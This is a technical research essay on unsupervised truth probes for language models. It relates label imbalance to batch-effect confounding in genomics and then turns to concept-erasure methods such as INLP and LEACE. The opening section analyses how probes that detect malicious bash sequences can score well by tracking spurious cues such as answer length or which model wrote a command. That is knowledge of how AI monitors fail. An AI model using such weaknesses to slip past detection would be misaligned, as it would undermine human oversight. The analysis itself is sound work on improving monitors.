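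| Method and model | Safe share in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | about 0.75 |
| All methods except easy-to-hard, 8B and 70B | 99% or 100% | no higher than 0.75 |
| Easy-to-hard, 8B | not applicable | 0.67 |
| Easy-to-hard, 70B | not applicable | 0.87 |

The easy-to-hard probe is a supervised probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It isn't trained on the bash data, so the share of safe sequences in that training set cannot affect it. It scores 0.87 on the larger model, which shows that the model's activations contain considerable usable information about which sequences are malicious. On the smaller model it scores 0.67, below what CCS can reach with balanced data, so training on easy labels is not a dependable substitute.

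At 99% safe, the variance factor for a two-valued truth signal is only 0.04, so a probe could follow even a minor distractor instead. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores on this dataset, even when balanced, to distractors such as answer length, and reports that imbalance often lowers the scores further. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would rank them little better than chance. Because the probes already scored low at 50% safe, the bash results give a poor estimate of how much harm imbalance alone does.

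Even the better scores are hard to interpret because a weaker language model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would rank those 58% above every malicious sequence and tie on the remaining 42%. Its AUROC would be 0.58 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.79, which is higher than 0.75. Canavan and colleagues report the stylistic difference but did not test whether any probe relied on it. Recomputing AUROC without the sequences that contain the weaker model's commands would test this.

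The bash data also bear on the asymmetry in the mathematics experiment. The right answer is "No" for every safe sequence and is likewise negative for every wrong solution, yet of the probes trained on these two one-sided sets, only those trained on wrong solutions still worked. This is weak evidence that having only negative answers is not enough to protect the truth signal, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

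### Balancing with imperfect labels

Canavan and colleagues suggest that a researcher without labels could approximately balance the training set by predicting each answer with a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and resampling so that the two predicted answers are equally common. They did not test this, but we can estimate how well it would work if the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds of question.

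| True label share | Classifier accuracy | Label share after resampling | Variance factor before | Variance factor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Resampling with a good classifier helps a lot when 90% of the answers are the same, but an 80% accurate one hardly helps when 99% are. In that case, about 96% of the questions the classifier assigns to the rare answer have the common one. These mistakes would make up nearly half of the resampled set. If they share a feature that caused them, such as an unusual but harmless command, resampling makes that feature far more common and gives the probe a new distractor to find. Canavan and colleagues similarly warn that rebalancing could have problems with salient features other than truth and with questions the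 model cannot answer.

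## What happens when a batch and the quantity of interest coincide?

If the answer to nearly every question is "No", nearly all the true statements end in "No" and nearly all the false ones end in "Yes". Biologists have the same problem when a laboratory processes most of the patients' samples in one batch and most of the healthy controls' samples in another. A difference between the batches then looks like a difference between patients and controls. Researchers have reanalysed several such studies and repeated a few with a better design, which provides some evidence on how well batch correction works.

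### Balanced and confounded designs

Suppose a study measures the activity of one gene in six treated samples and six controls, and a laboratory processes them in two batches of six. In the standard model, the effects of group and batch add up:

measurement = α + β (if treated) + γ (if in batch 1) + error

α is the level of a control sample in batch 2, β is the group effect that the researchers want to know, and γ is the batch effect. The table shows three ways of assigning the samples, with T for treated and C for control.

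| Design | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | T T T C C C | T T T C C C |
| Partly confounded | T T T T T C | T C C C C C |
| Fully confounded | T T T T T T | C C C C C C |

Statisticians write such a design as a matrix with one row per sample and one column per effect, with a 1 wherever the effect applies. In the balanced design, the "treated" column and the "batch 1" column are unrelated. In the partly confounded design, they agree for ten of the twelve samples. In the fully confounded design, they are identical, so the data depend on β and γ only through their sum.

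Irizarry (2015), in *Is it species or is it batch?*, gives a numerical example. If the observed difference is 10, a group effect of 7 and a batch effect of 3 fit the data as well as 3 and 7, or any other pair that sums to 10. Adding samples with the same design doesn't help, because they only repeat the constraint that the two effects sum to 10. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, warn that the batch effect is typically the larger part of the sum. They add that balancing groups across batches is not enough on its own, since uncorrected batch effects increase the spread within each group and can hide real differences.

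### Three ways to correct

Plain centring subtracts each batch's average from its samples without regard to group. It is the same arithmetic as group mean subtraction.

Protected correction estimates β and γ together but subtracts only the estimated batch effect. Researchers then analyse the corrected data as if there had been no batches.

A joint model also estimates β and γ together, but the researchers test the group effect within that model without producing a corrected dataset.

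Suppose β is 2, γ is 4 and there is no measurement error. The estimated difference between treated and control samples is then:

| Design | Uncorrected | Plain centring | Protected correction | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partly confounded | 4.67 | 1.11 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully confounded | 6 | 0 | no unique answer | no unique answer |

In the partly confounded design, the uncorrected difference is too large because most treated samples are in the batch with higher readings. Plain centring leaves 56% of the true difference. The other two procedures compare treated samples with controls from the same batch, where the difference is always 2. In the fully confounded design, no batch contains both groups, so neither procedure can make this comparison.

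The 56% comes from the earlier formula. If two batches are the same size, and a share p of the first and 1 − p of the second are treated, plain centring leaves 4p(1 − p) of the group difference. Here p is 5/6.

### Why protecting the group exaggerates confidence

Unlike plain centring, protected correction gives the right difference on average. However, Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that protected correction also makes this difference look more certain than it is.

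With real data, the estimated batch effect contains some error. Subtracting the estimate leaves every sample in a batch off by the same amount, which is a new, smaller batch effect. In the partly confounded design, batch 1 contains five treated samples and one control, so this error affects the difference between the groups. A later analysis that ignores the batches cannot account for it.

Nygaard and colleagues quantify this with an effective sample size. A batch with n_A samples from one group and n_B from the other contributes

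n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)

Each batch in the partly confounded design contributes 5/6, for a total of 1.67. The later analysis has six treated samples and six controls, for which the formula gives 3. The ratio is 0.56, which is again 4p(1 − p). If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the true standard error of the estimated difference is 0.77, but the later analysis would give about 0.58.

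In a large study with this imbalance, a test designed to give 5% false positives would give about 14%, and one designed for 0.1% would give about 1.4%. The relative excess is larger at strict thresholds, which geneticists need because they test thousands of genes at once. Collecting more samples doesn't reduce the excess, because the true and assumed sample sizes grow in proportion.

Nygaard and colleagues checked this by replacing real measurements with random numbers. They simulated 20,000 genes in two batches with the same 5:1 and 1:5 split and added a batch effect to 10% of the genes. They then corrected the data with ComBat, a popular batch-correction program, set to preserve differences between the groups. Too many genes appeared to differ between the groups, whether there were 12, 120 or 1,200 samples.

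They also reanalysed two published datasets. One compared the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone (34 samples) with a generic version (11 samples) across 17 chips, several of which held only one of the two drugs. Protected correction gave 2,011 genes with different activity, while a joint model gave 11. The other dataset had 30 samples in three batches, with treated-to-control ratios of 6:2, 3:4 and 9:6. Protected correction gave 1,003 genes and the joint model gave 377. By the formula above, the effective sample size in this second dataset is about 95% of the nominal one, so imbalance probably explains only part of the difference.

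Price and Robinson (2018), in *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned*, describe this happening in their own pilot study. They compared chemical marks on DNA in 30 placentas from three genetic groups, thinly spread over seven chips. Before correction, no site differed between the groups. After they ran ComBat, set to preserve differences between the groups, 9,612 sites differed in one comparison and 19,214 in the other. When they corrected a larger set of 59 samples, with fewer batch categories and without protecting the exact groups of interest, the excess of differing sites disappeared.

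Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, trace the problem to correlations that the correction creates. Even plain centring does this. After someone subtracts the mean of six independent measurements, each value depends slightly on the other five, and any two of them have a correlation of −0.2. With protected correction, the correlations also depend on how the groups are distributed over the batches. The covariance of the corrected data is proportional to

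M = (I − H)(I − H)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix that turns the raw measurements into estimated batch effects. H depends only on the design, so M can be calculated without knowing the true effects.

Their remedy, ComBat+Cor, runs ComBat as usual, calculates M, then tests the group effect with generalized least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated errors. M has no inverse, so they first add a little artificial noise to it. They tested the method on simulated data in which 2,000 of 20,000 genes truly differed between groups, using the highly unbalanced design of a bladder cancer study.

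| Method | Genes reported | Truly different | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat | 3,264 | 1,978 | 1,286 (39%) |
| ComBat+Cor | 2,001 | 1,926 | 75 (4%) |

ComBat+Cor removes most of the false findings and loses few real ones. On the Copaxone data, Li and colleagues found 1,928 genes with ComBat and none with ComBat+Cor. The correction does less well when batches differ strongly in their spread as well as their average. In a simulation of that case, ComBat alone had a false positive rate of 3.4%, and the extra step lowered the share of real differences found from 98% to 94%. The joint model's false positive rate in that simulation was 8.1%, above the 5% target.

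ComBat+Cor requires each sample's group label. It also doesn't work when batch and group are fully confounded, because after accounting for the group column, nothing is left of the batch column to calculate H from.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiment

In a well-known study, Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian ancestry, but ancestry was almost completely confounded with processing date. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, found from the dates in the raw data files that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004 and all the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006. They then estimated the share of genes that differed in each of four comparisons.

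| Comparison | Genes estimated to differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Earlier and later processing years | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, controlling for year | 0% |
| Earlier and later years, European samples only | 79% |

The last row shows that the processing year had a large effect even within one population. In their reply, Spielman and Cheung accepted that year and population were confounded and said that all but four of the European samples had the earlier dates. A comparison that controls for year therefore depends almost entirely on those four people, so the 0% does not show that the populations are alike. As Akey and colleagues wrote, the differences "cannot be uniquely attributed to biological causes". Spielman and Cheung defended their conclusions with other evidence, including a separate study and genetic variants that predicted gene activity.

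Only a new experiment can settle such a case, and two repeated experiments had opposite outcomes. The first followed a report from the Mouse ENCODE Consortium that gene activity in human and mouse tissues grouped by species more than by tissue, so that a mouse liver resembled other mouse organs more than a human liver. Gilad, Mizrahi-Man and colleagues (2015) found in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data* that only one of the five sequencing batches contained both species. After they corrected for batch with ComBat, the samples grouped by tissue. They acknowledged that the correction also removed most of the species effect, and called the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". According to an update by Irizarry, one of the original researchers then repeated a small version of the experiment without the confounding, and the samples grouped by species again.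 The correction had produced the result most biologists expected, apparently by removing a real effect.

The other repeat showed that the original finding was probably false. *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (Buhule, Minster and colleagues, 2014) compared DNA marks in 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men, with the two groups' samples on separate chips. It found differences at 25,650 sites before correction and 94,191 after correction with ComBat. The team then drew another 92 men from the same population and balanced the two groups across the chips. This time they found no differences, with or without correction. The two sets of men differed slightly in age and weight, but Buhule and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain such a large change.

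Technical checks had not revealed a problem in the first set. ComBat had brought repeated measurements of the same person closer together, which seemed to show that it had removed the batch effects.

### Answer words as batches

The terms of the two fields correspond closely:

| Biology | Contrast pairs |
|---|---|
| Sample | Completed text |
| Batch | Answer token, or a combination of prompt wording and answer token |
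| Batch effect γ | Answer-token offset s |
| Treated or control | True or false |
| Group effect β | Truth gap t |
| Balance of the groups across batches | Label share p |
| Plain centring | Group mean subtraction |

If the answer to a share p of the questions is "Yes", then a share p of the "Yes" texts and a share 1 − p of the "No" texts are true. The design is balanced when p = ½, partly confounded when p = 5/6, as in the example above, and fully confounded when p = 1.

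Burns and colleagues normalized each prompt separately, so every combination of prompt and answer word is its own batch in their experiments. Small batches are more likely to be one-sided. If 90% of all answers are "Yes" and a prompt has only ten questions, there is a 35% chance that all ten answers are "Yes". When that happens, the subtraction completely removes a two-valued truth signal from that prompt.

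Contrast pairs differ from most biological studies in that every question appears in both batches. Irizarry's comparison of species is similar. Subtracting mouse liver measurements from human liver measurements cancels whatever is common to livers but leaves the species and batch effects combined. Likewise, taking the difference within a contrast pair removes the question's content but leaves s and t combined.

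A biologist can measure a batch effect by processing the same treated sample in both batches, since the sample remains treated. This method doesn't work for a contrast pair, because replacing "Yes" with "No" also changes whether the statement is true. The two effects are therefore fully confounded within each pair, and researchers can separate them only by comparing pairs with different correct answers. The offset s lies halfway between the average difference for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and the average difference for those whose correct answer is "No", but researchers need labels to compute these averages.

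Protected correction and the joint model need the same labels, so without them only plain centring is possible. Centring avoids the exaggerated confidence that Nygaard and colleagues describe, but it shrinks the truth signal whenever the labels are unbalanced. Protecting labels guessed by a classifier would bring back the exaggerated confidence, because the correction could make the data match the guesses.

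### Correction when the factor of interest is unknown

Some biologists also have to correct data without knowing the groups, for example when looking for new subtypes of a cancer. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015) study this problem in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor …*. Contrast pairs are slightly easier, since we know which text ends in "Yes". However, Jacob and colleagues point out that even when the batches are known, the wanted and unwanted effects cannot be separated without further information, and they propose two sources of it.

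Researchers can estimate the unwanted variation from control genes, which respond to the unwanted factors but not to the factor of interest, and then remove it fully or partly. They can also use replicates, which are samples from the same tissue processed under different conditions, because the difference between two replicates contains only unwanted variation.

They tested these methods on simulated data. The errors below are measured against the correct data, so 0 would be perfect.

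| Method | Factors unrelated | Strongly related | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Control genes, full removal | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Control genes, partial removal | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the factors were strongly related, ComBat did worse than no correction. Partial removal did much better, even when the factors were identical, but it did not separate them. The simulated wanted and unwanted effects were equally large, so removing nothing and removing everything give the same error. Removing half of the shared variation would give an error of about 0.33, close to the 0.34 in the table. Removing half would work poorly for contrast pairs, where s is probably much larger than t. In the film-review example with an offset of 10, a truth gap of 2 and only favourable reviews, removing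 half the average difference leaves 6, of which 5 comes from the answer word.

Jacob and colleagues also tried to recover the sex of ten patients from 84 brain samples that three laboratories had processed. Centring by laboratory and brain region removed the clusters for both, but the samples still did not group by sex. CCS and the top-component method rely on the factor of interest being the most prominent one left after the known nuisances are removed, and here it was not. With replicates, the samples separated perfectly by sex when the researchers kept only a few highly variable genes, and less well when they kept more.

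A language model has no obvious equivalent of control genes, because nobody knows in advance which parts of an activation respond to the answer word but not to truth. The two texts of a contrast pair cannot serve as replicates because one is true and the other false.

A reference set is more promising. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* describes a correction that subtracts the average of a shared reference sample in each batch, instead of the average of the whole batch. For contrast pairs, the reference could be a set of easy questions with known, balanced answers. The difference between its "Yes" and "No" averages is s, so subtracting these averages from the unlabelled data would leave t intact at any label share. This requires the answer word to have nearly the same effect in both sets. With an offset of 10, a 20%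 mismatch would be as large as a truth gap of 2.

Researchers could also ask every question in two opposite forms, such as whether a review is positive and whether it is negative. "Positive? Yes" and "Negative? No" are either both true or both false, so they are nearly replicates with different answer words. If researchers average the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts over both forms together, the label share is exactly ½ without using any labels, and subtracting the averages would no longer delete the truth signal. But if every review is favourable, every true text is a claim that the review is positive, and every false text is a claim that it is negative. Truth is then fully confounded with what the text claims, so a probe could learn to detect positive claims instead of true ones.

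## How does batch correction remove real signal, and how is this detected?

Batch correction can delete real differences even without confounding, when every batch contains the same mix of groups. Biologists call any removal of real signal along with the unwanted variation overcorrection. The opposite failure, undercorrection, leaves technical differences in the data. Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* that which variation is unwanted depends on the research question. For example, differences between donors are a nuisance to someone looking for cell types that all people share, but not to someone studying how people vary.

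### Losing signal in a balanced design

In a balanced design, plain centring preserves the difference between groups, but more flexible methods can shrink it. Oytam and colleagues examined a dataset of 12 samples in three batches, each containing one sample from each of four experimental conditions. ComBat removed 23% of the variance between conditions and 32% of the variance among samples of the same condition. A likely reason is that ComBat adjusts each batch's spread as well as its average. With only four samples in a batch, one outlier can make the batch look too spread out, and ComBat did pull one such outlier closer to the rest of its batch.

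Shrinking the difference between conditions makes it harder to detect, while shrinking the spread within conditions makes differences look more certain than they are.

A correction can also fail because its estimate of the nuisance contains signal. Jacob and colleagues simulated a case where the factor of interest was unrelated to the unwanted factor. When they used genes that responded to the factor of interest as controls, the error of full removal rose from 0.17 to 0.74, which was higher than the error with no correction. The error of partial removal rose less, from 0.23 to 0.48.

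### How common methods delete signal

One popular correction removes the top principal components, assuming that technical effects cause the largest variation. Suppose a batch effect has a variance of 9 and the signal, at right angles to it, has a variance of 4. Removing one component deletes the batch effect, and removing two deletes the signal as well. If the batch effect's variance were 3, removing one component would delete the signal and leave the batch effect.

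Methods that estimate hidden factors have the same problem. They look for a few unrecorded variables that could explain why many genes vary together, but a real biological difference also makes genes vary together. In *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Prieto León, De Troyer and colleagues (2025) compare methods that look for these factors in control genes, in replicates, or in the residuals after fitting the factor of interest. RUV4, which uses the residuals, assumes that the unwanted factors are unrelated to the factor of interest. Prieto León and colleagues advise including the estimated factors in a joint model instead of subtracting them first.

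Single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells, often correct batches by aligning similar cells. In the mutual nearest neighbours method, two cells from different batches form a pair if each is among the other's closest matches. The method treats the difference between them as a batch effect, which is reasonable if they are the same cell type. But if a cell type occurs in only one batch, its closest match in another batch is a different type, and the correction may merge the two. Li, Lücken and colleagues report that in the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which combined 14 datasets, megakaryocytes and regulatory T cells were no longer distinguishable after integration, although earlier studies had identified them in individual datasets.

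*Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data* tests for this kind of error by deleting the insulin-producing beta cells from all but one of the five batches in a pancreas dataset. A method that forces the batches to match should then place the remaining beta cells among other cell types. The paper's method, scETM, still produced clusters that agreed closely with the known cell types, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

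### Limiting the correction by its risk

Oytam and colleagues designed their own method, Harman, to stop before it removes too much. Harman splits the data into principal components and moves each batch's average part of the way to zero:

corrected score = k × batch average + (score − batch average)

With k = 0, this is plain centring, and with k = 1 it changes nothing. Harman sets k separately for each component by estimating how far the batch averages would differ from zero by chance.

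In one dataset corrected with Harman, seven treatments had four replicates each, and each of the four batches contained one replicate of every treatment. Without a batch effect, any replicate could equally well have been in any batch, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible batches. The averages of these possible batches show how much variation to expect by chance. Harman lowers k until the remaining spread of the actual batch averages has a likelihood equal to a limit set by the user, typically 5%. In this dataset, k was 0.26 for the first component and 0.33 for the second. Harman kept 63% of the total variance and ComBat kept 52%, yet a separate test found less evidence of a remaining batch effect after Harman than after ComBat.

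Oytam and colleagues describe the 5% as the risk that some of the removed variation is real signal, but strictly it is the probability of such a large spread if there were no batch effect. The calculation also assumes that the batches have a similar composition. When their compositions differ, real group differences also shift the batch averages, and Harman can treat those differences as batch effects.

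Harman's conservative correction matters most in small batches, where averages vary a lot by chance. Oytam and colleagues note that with hundreds of samples per batch, subtracting the whole average may be satisfactory. With hundreds of contrast pairs, Harman would therefore do almost the same thing as subtracting the group mean, and would not protect the truth signal when labels are unbalanced.

### Checking signals that should survive

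Somekh, Shen-Orr and Kohane (2019) propose a test based on pairs of genes known to work together (*Batch correction evaluation framework using a-priori gene-gene associations*). They used a database that combines thousands of experiments to select 1,935 pairs with strong evidence of an association and 1,555 with almost none. They then corrected gene activity data from six human tissues in five ways and used AUROC to measure how well correlations in the corrected data separated the two kinds of pair.

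ComBat and regression on known nuisances did better than removing principal components or estimated hidden factors. The known nuisances included the processing batch and the time between death and sampling. In fat tissue, the correlation between INSR and PTPN11, two genes involved in insulin signalling, was 0.53 after the regression and about zero after removing principal components.

Two genes that both respond to the time since death will correlate even without a biological link, so a lower correlation does not always mean that real signal was lost. The test therefore needs the unassociated pairs too. In fat tissue, removing principal components or hidden factors pushed the correlations of both associated and unassociated pairs towards zero. Somekh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their unassociated pairs may be associated in particular tissues, and that the database covers healthy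 and diseased people while most of the tissue came from healthy donors after death.

Another approach is to add a signal of known size and measure how much of it remains after correction. Aguirre-Larracoechea, Hurtado-Navarro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays*. They measured 25 immune proteins in blood plasma from 127 patients with colorectal cancer, over three days. They then simulated data with similar averages, spreads and correlations to the real data, and added an artificial patient characteristic that shifted some of the proteins by about 0.8 standard deviations. None of the seven correction methods used information about this characteristic.

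When the characteristic was unrelated to batch, correction reduced its effect by at most 5%. Under the strongest confounding modelled, correction reduced the effect by 16% to 22%, and it remained statistically significant. These losses are smaller than the 44% that plain centring removes with a 5:1 and 1:5 split, probably because the confounding was milder. For two equal batches, where 4p(1 − p) is the share of the effect that remains, a loss of 16% to 22% occurs when about 70% to 73% of one batch and 27% to 30% of the other are treated. This comparison is rough because the simulated batches and most of the methods were different.

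Aguirre-Larracoechea and colleagues also looked for signs of lost signal in the real data. The order of patients within each day hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.998 for the six methods that worked on all 25 proteins. This is weak evidence that the signal survived, because subtracting a constant from every value in a batch cannot change their order. The correlations between proteins changed a lot, with an agreement of only 0.37 to 0.44 between those before and after correction. This change is hard to interpret, because batch effects create correlations that a good method should remove.

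### Correcting data that have no batch effect

If there is no batch effect, a correction should change almost nothing. Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested this in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*. They randomly split the cells of real datasets into two equal "batches", applied eight correction methods, and repeated this 25 times.

On a set of human blood cells, clusters before and after correction agreed well for ComBat (an adjusted Rand index of 0.93) and Harmony (0.92), less well for Seurat (0.82), and much less for the other five methods. For comparison, half the sequencing reads were discarded from one batch in each of two other datasets. Only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than discarding the reads did.

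Correction also created new differences. In the uncorrected blood data, 154 or 179 genes differed between two types of immune cell, depending on the statistical model. After correction with Seurat or the mutual nearest neighbours method, over 800 differed. In a set of intestinal cells, when the model included batch, the same two methods and ComBat raised the number of differing genes from around 200 to around 1,900 of the 2,000 tested. ComBat can therefore preserve clusters well and still distort comparisons between them. The distortion was smaller when Antonsson and Melsted used the corrected data only to form clusters, then compared the clusters using the original measurements.

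Harmony performed best overall. It makes smaller corrections where the batches already mix well locally, and attempts to turn this feature off worsened its results.

A method that never changes the data would pass this test perfectly, so passing does not show that a method removes real batch effects. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation for single cell data integration and harmonization* illustrates the same limitation with an overcorrection score, where values near zero indicate little risk. On a set of normal and perturbed T cells, Scanorama scored 0.0 but failed to bring cells of the same type together. Harmony scored above 0.35 on these cells, so its good results on randomly divided data do not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere.

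### Negative controls, replicates and positive controls

Most remedies for overcorrection depend on something that the researchers know in advance. The model that Jacob and colleagues use shows what each kind of knowledge contributes:

Y = Xβ + Wα + noise

Y contains the measurements of every gene in every sample. X is the factor of interest, W contains the unwanted factors, and β and α are their effects on each gene. Control genes, also called negative controls, have a β of zero, so researchers can estimate W from the variation these genes share. Replicates have the same X, so researchers can estimate α from the differences between them. Positive controls are differences known to be real, which researchers use to check whether the correction preserved Xβ.

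| Control | What it identifies | Assumption | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control features | How strongly the nuisance affected each sample | They carry no signal but respond to the same nuisance as other features | The correction deletes signal or misses part of the nuisance |
| Replicates across batches | Which features the nuisance affects | The real signal is the same in each replicate | The correction treats real differences as nuisance |
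| Positive controls | Whether known signals remain | The known signals are present and resemble the unknown ones | Strong known signals may survive while weak unknown ones disappear |

*Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression in innate and adaptive immune cells* used two of these. Its negative controls were 575 housekeeping genes, which carry out basic functions in most cells. The researchers chose between four versions of the correction by comparing how often each detected 193 links between genetic variants and gene activity that earlier studies had established.

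Good negative controls are hard to find, and Prieto León and colleagues show that the wrong ones can both hide real differences and produce false ones. *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data* uses eight kinds of microbe that the researchers added to the samples, plus about 1,000 others with the least evidence of a difference between two pigs. Selecting those 1,000 requires knowing which pig each sample came from. It can also go wrong if a batch effect cancels a real difference, because the microbe would then look like a good control.

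Microscopy studies of drug effects often use untreated cells as controls. Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* that normalizing to the average of a whole plate can hide the signal if most samples on the plate look alike. A truth probe has the same problem when most answers are the same. In the microscopy studies, normalizing to the untreated cells avoids this problem if there are enough of them, and Serrano and colleagues recommend at least nine control samples.

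Replicates help remove a nuisance factor only if they differ in it. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* warns that replicate-based correction fails when batch and biology are perfectly confounded. If a laboratory processes all the treated replicates in one batch and all the controls in another, no two replicates of the same condition differ in batch. Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating extra replicates with the same biology but different unwanted factors.

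When real replicates are missing, Prieto León and colleagues build artificial ones. They pool randomly drawn cells of the same type and experimental condition within each batch, then compare the pools across batches. To do this, they need labels for the factor of interest, and they assume that differences between the pools are mostly technical.

### Why well-mixed batches can still have lost the signal

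Researchers often judge a correction by how thoroughly it mixes the batches. kBET, for example, tests whether the mix of batches around each cell matches the mix in the whole dataset. A correction that gave every cell identical values would mix the batches perfectly and delete all the biology. This may have happened to a lesser degree with the method LIGER. *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings* reports that LIGER had a competitive kBET score but that its results agreed poorly with known cell types. In the immunoassay study, the correction that Aguirre-Larracoechea and colleagues selected reduced the average share of variance due to batch to 0.4% in both sets of proteins, from 21% in one and 36% in the other. This drop shows that the batches became alike, but not whether the correction also removed differences between patients.

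If the treatment groups are unevenly distributed across batches, perfect mixing of the batches is a sign that the correction removed real signal. Suppose the treatment effect is 2, and the ratio of treated to untreated samples is 5:1 in one batch and 1:5 in the other. After a correction that removed only the batch effect, the batch averages would still differ by 1.33, so a method that makes them equal has also removed part of the treatment effect.

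Contrast pairs can lose real signal in the same way. Removing only the answer-token offset would leave the average "Yes" and "No" activations (2p − 1)t apart, but subtracting each group's mean makes them equal at every label share p.

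## What is lost when a direction is projected out?

Instead of subtracting group means, researchers can delete the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, projection turns an activation x into

x′ = x − (u · x) u

For example, if u points along the first of two axes, the activation (7, 3) becomes (0, 3), and every other activation's first coordinate also becomes 0. The projection removes any part of the truth gap t that lay along that axis, both in the current data and in all later data projected the same way. Subtraction only shifts each group by a fixed amount, so a probe can still use every direction.

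Researchers can apply projection to a new text without knowing which group it belongs to. This advantage matters when the unwanted feature is, say, the gender of a biography's subject. It matters much less for contrast pairs, because the researcher appended the answer word and always knows what it is.

### From many projections to one

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted feature, delete the direction it uses, and repeat on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They used INLP to remove gender from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, so the embeddings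 still contained gender information that linear classifiers could not detect.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection can give protection comparable to INLP's if it removes the direction between the two groups' means. INLP needs more rounds because a classifier's weights usually point somewhat away from this direction, so projecting them out leaves part of the difference between the means for the next classifier to find.

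### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation. "Better" means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression.

A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output at the group's mean. With a convex loss, replacing each output in a group with that average cannot increase the loss. If the groups have the same mean, this replacement gives every text the same output, so the classifier was no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, starting from the best constant guess and adding a small weight along the difference between the means lowers the logistic loss.

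Many maps make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Q keeps only the directions along which the whitened group means differ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two groups, m for the difference between their means and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, this simplifies to

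r(x) = x − k m,  where  k = mᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / mᵀΣ⁻¹m

LEACE subtracts a multiple k of m from each activation x, leaving r(x). Adding m to x raises k by exactly 1, so r(x) stays the same. LEACE therefore removes m, as an ordinary projection does, but it calculates k differently.

Suppose m = (1, 1), and the data are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. An ordinary projection subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each, which adds much of the second coordinate's variation to the first. Whitening divides the second coordinate by 10, which turns m into (1, 0.1), so the amount LEACE removes depends almost entirely on the first coordinate. The average squared change is about 2 with LEACE, compared with about 50 with the ordinary projection.

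The choice of erasure method matters when a model has to keep working with the edited activations. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, a projection that also equalizes the means but ignores correlations between features. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. In a separate test on BERT, a smaller model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still did not fully hide the parts of speech, while LEACE removed 17.

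Group mean subtraction already satisfies the theorem on the data used to compute the means, because it sets both group means to zero. LEACE fitted to the same centred activations would therefore change nothing. For contrast pairs, projection makes a difference only if researchers apply it before the subtraction, or fit it on one dataset and use it on another.

### How much of the truth gap a projection deletes

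In the additive model, the difference between the raw group means is m = s + (2p − 1)t, so projecting out m usually deletes some of t. If θ is the angle between s and t, an ordinary projection leaves this share of the squared length of t:

|s|² sin²θ / |s + (2p − 1)t|²

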